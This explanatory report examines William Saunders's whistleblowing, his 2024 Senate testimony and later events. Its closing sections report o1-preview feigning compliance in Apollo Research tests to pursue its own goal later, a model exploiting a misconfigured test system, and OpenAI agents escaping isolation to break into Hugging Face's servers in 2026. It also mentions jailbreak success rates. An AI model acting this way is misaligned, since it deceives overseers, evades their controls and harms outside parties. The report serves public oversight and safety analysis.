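They also disputed OpenAI's arguments. Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI rules, they wrote, and could override California's law if it ever did. OpenAI had warned that it might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act, but stayed. It had already voluntarily promised to do most of what the bill required. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position.

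Their doubts about Congress have proved largely justified so far. The warning about companies leaving is harder to judge, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

Saunders also criticised Anthropic, though less harshly. Anthropic had persuaded legislators to remove a planned Frontier Model Division, a state body with expertise in advanced AI. It argued that the body's mandate was too vague and that the body might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the big companies, depending on its "opinions or political agenda". Anthropic also preferred to rely on liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Under that approach, sceptics about catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against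 it, "at their own peril".

Saunders replied that the division could not have fined anyone and would only have advised the attorney general. He wrote that Anthropic could have proposed a better design, or lower fines for companies that had not yet caused harm. On liability, he argued that a company would not be the only one in danger. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated a risk or did not believe in it, and he thought the threat of paying damages would do little to change such a person's mind.

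That last point is his strongest. His defense of the division was weaker, since he admitted that he was no expert in designing government agencies and could imagine it working badly. He also credited Anthropic with some good faith for reexamining the amended bill and finding that it "presents a feasible compliance burden".

### The four demands in 2026

Since then OpenAI has changed its rules, California has passed a narrower law called SB 53, and members of Congress have proposed a federal one. None of these gives the signatories everything they asked for.

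| | No ban on criticism or threat to equity | Anonymous channel | Open criticism | Going public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's changes in 2024 | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| California's SB 53 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 | Not at issue | Not at issue | Disputed | Not at issue |

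OpenAI has gone furthest on the right to criticise. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of abandoning its non-profit roots. Goldman lists William R. Saunders among them, along with Kokotajlo and Jeff Wu, who had led the neuron project with Saunders. OpenAI answered that its non-profit was not "going anywhere". Under the old exit agreement, any of the twelve who had signed it would have risked losing their equity.

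OpenAI's internal channel is harder to assess. The company told senators in July 2024 that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" that March, the month after Saunders left, and that its employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, but the signatories had also wanted a route to an independent organisation, which an internal line doesn't provide.

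SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to deal with the problem. Developers may not use contracts to stop such reports. The largest developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report internally and pass those reports to their directors every quarter.

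The law's main weakness is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The law might not protect an engineer who came across a danger while working on something else. Even Saunders, who studied how models work internally, might have had to argue that he qualified.

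The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further in some ways. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 with support from both parties. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers, and of security flaws that could let outsiders steal an AI model. It would also make any contract that waives these rights unenforceable, which would stop other companies from copying OpenAI's old agreement. But it would protect only reports made to the government or within the company, not to the press or a watchdog group, and it probably would not cover fears about highly speculative harms.

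In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass the proposals. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even under a good law, retaliation can be hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

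### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, Saunders's former employer. METR was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details.

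Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that Korbak followed the policies as they stood, although OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Balesni, with the knowledge of executives and board members, was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that IT had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

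*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three advocates for whistleblowers, points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a voluntary White House accord in September that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Earlier that month, Altman had said that giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

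The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it doesn't prove what happened. A company can welcome evaluators and still limit what individual employees send them. OpenAI has not published evidence for its accusation, and the researchers are describing their own conduct. But if the rules were still changing, it is less likely that all of the policies were "clear".

The case bears most directly on the demand for open criticism. Employees have been able to speak publicly about risk on a scale that was hard to imagine in 2024. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees signed a 2026 petition about pacing AI development. The "Right to Warn" signatories also wanted people to be free to raise concerns with independent experts, provided they protected trade secrets. If the three researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished them for something close to that, but if OpenAI's is right, they went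 beyond limits that the signatories accepted.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly have protected the three researchers' conversations with METR or with other companies, because both cover reports to the government or within the company. The researchers asked OpenAI to write down how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

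## His Senate testimony on AI safety, checked against the record

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists three other witnesses: Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

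All four witnesses testified under oath, which made it risky to lie about facts, but much of what Saunders said was forecast or judgement. Nobody from OpenAI testified that day, and Blumenthal asked Saunders to expand on his points rather than defend them.

### How soon AGI might arrive

In his prepared statement, Saunders said it was "plausible that an AGI system could be built in as little as three years", though significant gaps remained. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put "at least a 10% chance" on something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, according to Hendrix's transcript. He added that many people at OpenAI talked about similar odds, and that it would probably take longer.

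These are separate claims, since a system could be very dangerous without being able to do most jobs. Both periods end in September 2027 if counted from the hearing. The second may end sooner, because he seems to have been recalling an estimate he made while still at OpenAI.

One rough test of the first claim is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

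By that measure, no public system yet meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The index also leaves out in-person work. Still, the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and Saunders's three-year period doesn't end for another nine months. His date looks much more reasonable now than it may have looked to a sceptic in 2024.

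The 10% claim is harder to prove wrong, because he thought the danger would probably take longer to arrive. But something close to it happened less than two years after the hearing, when OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, which describes the model before safeguards.

Saunders's own example of rapid progress was less accurate. In high school he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and he told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 system had gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal.

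OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a version of o1 with extra training in programming ranked in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours to solve six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It wrote many candidate programs, and a selection procedure chose which to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with about 156 if it had submitted programs at random. It passed the gold-medal threshold, with 362 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem.

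What he described happened a year later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that in 2025 an OpenAI system kept to the 50-submission limit and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. This time OpenAI used general-purpose models with no special training for the contest.

The other witnesses put less emphasis on dates. Toner said that many people inside the leading companies expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, and some expected it in as little as one to three, so Saunders's figure was at the early end of these estimates. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she also warned that scientists had no agreed method for measuring progress towards AGI.

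Mitchell doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. She said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and that developers would do better to choose the tasks they wanted done and build a model for each. They could then test each model more rigorously and limit it to the area where it was useful. OpenAI's definition of AGI avoids part of her objection by referring to work instead of intelligence, but "most economically valuable work" still covers thousands of different tasks.

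Harris thought the date of AGI's arrival "might not be that important". He worked on deepfakes, bias and election interference, and had found that researchers at conferences on preventing human extinction wanted much the same laws as he did: licences for developers, liability for harm, and labels showing where content came from. That is a good argument for passing those laws early. The date matters more for rules aimed only at very advanced systems, because legislators need to know how long they have to write them. Saunders said that if AGI did not come in three years, it would come in five or ten, and that the country needed rules in either case.

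### Biological weapons

Saunders called o1 the first system to show "steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. His description closely follows the one in the system card, a report on safety tests that OpenAI (2024) published with the model. OpenAI gave both released versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, a Medium rating for this reason.

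Saunders left out two of OpenAI's qualifications. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already knew so much. It also said the models could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills. Later in the hearing, Saunders himself distinguished between experts and novices, and described help for novices as a danger of future models. OpenAI wrote that the result might be a "leading indicator" of what was to come, which is close to what he meant by "steps".

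OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, again gave a Medium rating. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a product called ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) called this a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stronger safeguards that a High rating requires.

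Saunders also told senators that people could talk any existing AI system into giving forbidden advice, which is called jailbreaking. The o1 system card supports him. When outside testers used automated methods to rework requests the models had refused, o1-preview resisted 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%.

### Launch dates and safety tests

His most direct criticism was that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Asked about incentives, he said the company would tell customers when a product would ship and only then work out how much safety testing it could fit in, "subject to office politics".

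Toner described the same pattern across the industry and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. When Blumenthal pressed her for examples from OpenAI, she gave two, both from news reports.

The first incident involved the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review products built on OpenAI's models. Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited the release in a letter to Altman and dated it to 2022. It shows that an internal safety process could fail before a big launch, although Microsoft was the company that bypassed the board.

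The second was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event. Toner said that people inside the company had worried about whether it could carry out its safety commitments in time. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about a Washington Post article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety process for that launch. This fits Saunders's account well, but he had left three months earlier and did not witness it.

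The o1 system card contains evidence of hurried outside testing that neither of them mentioned. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the later version on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September. METR found that the models did no better than the best public model on its tests of autonomous work. However, small changes to the surrounding software improved the results substantially and many of the failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently say how capable the models might be, though a longer test might have settled this.

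Hawley read Toner Altman's statement that OpenAI tested extensively and consulted outside experts before every release. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Mitchell added that companies often leave safety staff out of critical decisions, and that these staff struggle to get promoted because nobody can prove that a disaster would have happened without them.

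Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended entirely on how fast the research advanced. If the company's most aggressive predictions were right, she had "serious concerns", and if they were wrong she was somewhat less worried. Her answer is more careful than Saunders's and is still sound, because she said what would change her mind. Progress since then has been fast enough to support her serious concerns.

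The best recent evidence on the other side is Astra, which OpenAI delayed on safety grounds.

### Who could have taken GPT-4

Saunders testified that OpenAI had security flaws for long periods that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

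Saunders's claim that security flaws would have let hundreds of people take GPT-4 is serious, and he was in a position to know. But he did not describe the flaws, date them or allege that anyone had used them, so outsiders cannot check the claim without OpenAI's records. He gave a plausible explanation, which was that OpenAI had a goal of "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers down. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board supports the claim that security was poor, but it does not confirm that hundreds of people could have taken GPT-4. The two men had also worked on the same team, so they may have been describing the same problems.

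A 2023 break-in showed that OpenAI's defences could fail, but an outsider carried it out, so it isn't evidence for Saunders's claim about what employees could do from inside. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) mentions reports of a hack among the reasons senators wrote to Altman that summer.

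Saunders thought the theft of a model could be worse for the United States than falling behind. He told Blumenthal that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Compute is the processing power used to train and study models. Saunders told the Senate that the leaders of the team doing this work, and many of its key researchers, had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

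*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20%. Each quarter it got a much smaller share of the regular budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for more between budget meetings. One of them said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

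Five of the sources said the problem got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and did not return to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. The sources all spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell how independent they were of Saunders.

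Leike, who had been Saunders's manager, gave a similar account publicly. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat" to products. Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Saunders's statement about the team's leaders therefore fits Leike much better than Sutskever.

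OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether safety researchers might do better inside the main research group than separate from it, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left.

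Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which work the promise covered and over what period. NDTV reported that the company told senators in the summer of 2024 that it would continue to uphold its 20% commitment to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI also said it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, a narrower purpose than safety in general. It also set no yearly minimum for the four years, which don't end until July 2027. One of Kahn's sources pointed out that the company could have provided 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

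Saunders said only that the researchers had struggled to get what they needed. Leike said the same publicly, as did Kahn's sources.

### AI that hides misbehaviour

Saunders told the senators that developers train AI systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing. He warned that this would not be enough for systems that could manipulate their supervisors in new ways, or "hide misbehavior until deployed". This problem motivated his research on AI critics.

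Tests of o1 had already found a simple version of it. Apollo Research gave o1-preview a goal and strongly nudged the model to pursue it. While working, the model came across a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version of the test, it also found evidence that the developers would deploy it only if it did what they wanted, and in another, that they had already deployed it and were barely watching. In the first version, the model sometimes did what the developers wanted so that it could pursue its original goal later, and it wrote out this plan in its reasoning.

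The set-up was artificial, and Apollo did not think o1-preview could scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, though it said current tests could not rule this out. OpenAI also used another model to check o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 made-up prompts, and this flagged 0.8% of the responses as deceptive. In about half of those, o1-preview's reasoning seemed to show that the answer was wrong, for example when it invented references that it couldn't look up. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any purpose except to satisfy the request.

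Another of OpenAI's tests was an early sign of what happened in 2026. In a hacking exercise, the target computer failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer anyway. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal in an unexpected way.

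In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked at the time of the hearing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of agents had joined in after communicating with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

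Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Altman in September that OpenAI's answers to his questions were insufficient and revealed "significant security errors" by the company and by the makers of software it relied on (Casar, 2026). One error was improper sandboxing. Sandboxing means sealing off a program so that it can't affect other systems. Casar also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for.

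The incident is strong evidence for Saunders's broader warning that companies were not ready to control more capable systems. It supports his point about hidden misbehaviour less directly, because the agents got out during a test, while he had warned about systems that behave well in tests and misbehave after release. Better sandboxing might have stopped the break-in, but it would not have changed what led the agents to attempt it.

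### What he asked Congress to do

Besides protection for whistleblowers, Saunders asked for people independent of the company to test AI systems before and after release and share the results. He also wanted an independent body to oversee developers and a law requiring them to be more open. For oversight and openness, he endorsed a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted, which also included licences for developers of high-risk AI and liability for harm.

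He suggested that the strictest requirements apply only once testers found specific dangerous capabilities in a system, so that developers of ordinary systems would face few new burdens. Companies had begun to adopt voluntary rules of this kind, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but no law enforced them.

Such a scheme depends heavily on reliable tests. After a few days with o1-preview, METR could not say how capable it might be, and a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested could pass when it should fail. Testing after release would catch some of what earlier tests missed, but that may be too late for the worst dangers. For this reason, Toner wanted the government to fund research on measuring AI. She also wanted it to license independent auditors so that lawmakers would not have to rely on companies' own accounts.

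Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after release. Toner welcomed this but said its success would depend on details such as timing and access. Harris put little faith in voluntary promises. He said that when Facebook chose to show fewer viral videos, TikTok took the audience, and Facebook later competed for it again with similar videos.

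Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation. Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would do more damage to innovation, as Chernobyl did to nuclear power. He also argued that companies would be better off knowing the rules in advance. Otherwise a company might spend billions of dollars on a system, find unresolved dangers just before launch, and have a strong reason to release it anyway. He said he believed people could work out how to make the technology safe.

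His argument is persuasive for catastrophic risks, where one failure could do more harm than years of delay. But it isn't enough to justify any particular rule, and the other witnesses were more specific about the benefits and drawbacks of rules. Toner acknowledged that heavy-handed rules can inhibit innovation, but pointed out that making banks pay for credit card fraud had led them to invent better security. Mitchell preferred laws that set goals to laws that dictate methods. A ban on inferring people's gender, for example, might stop developers from checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

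Congress has not yet passed a law of the kind Saunders wanted. As of early December 2026, it had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.
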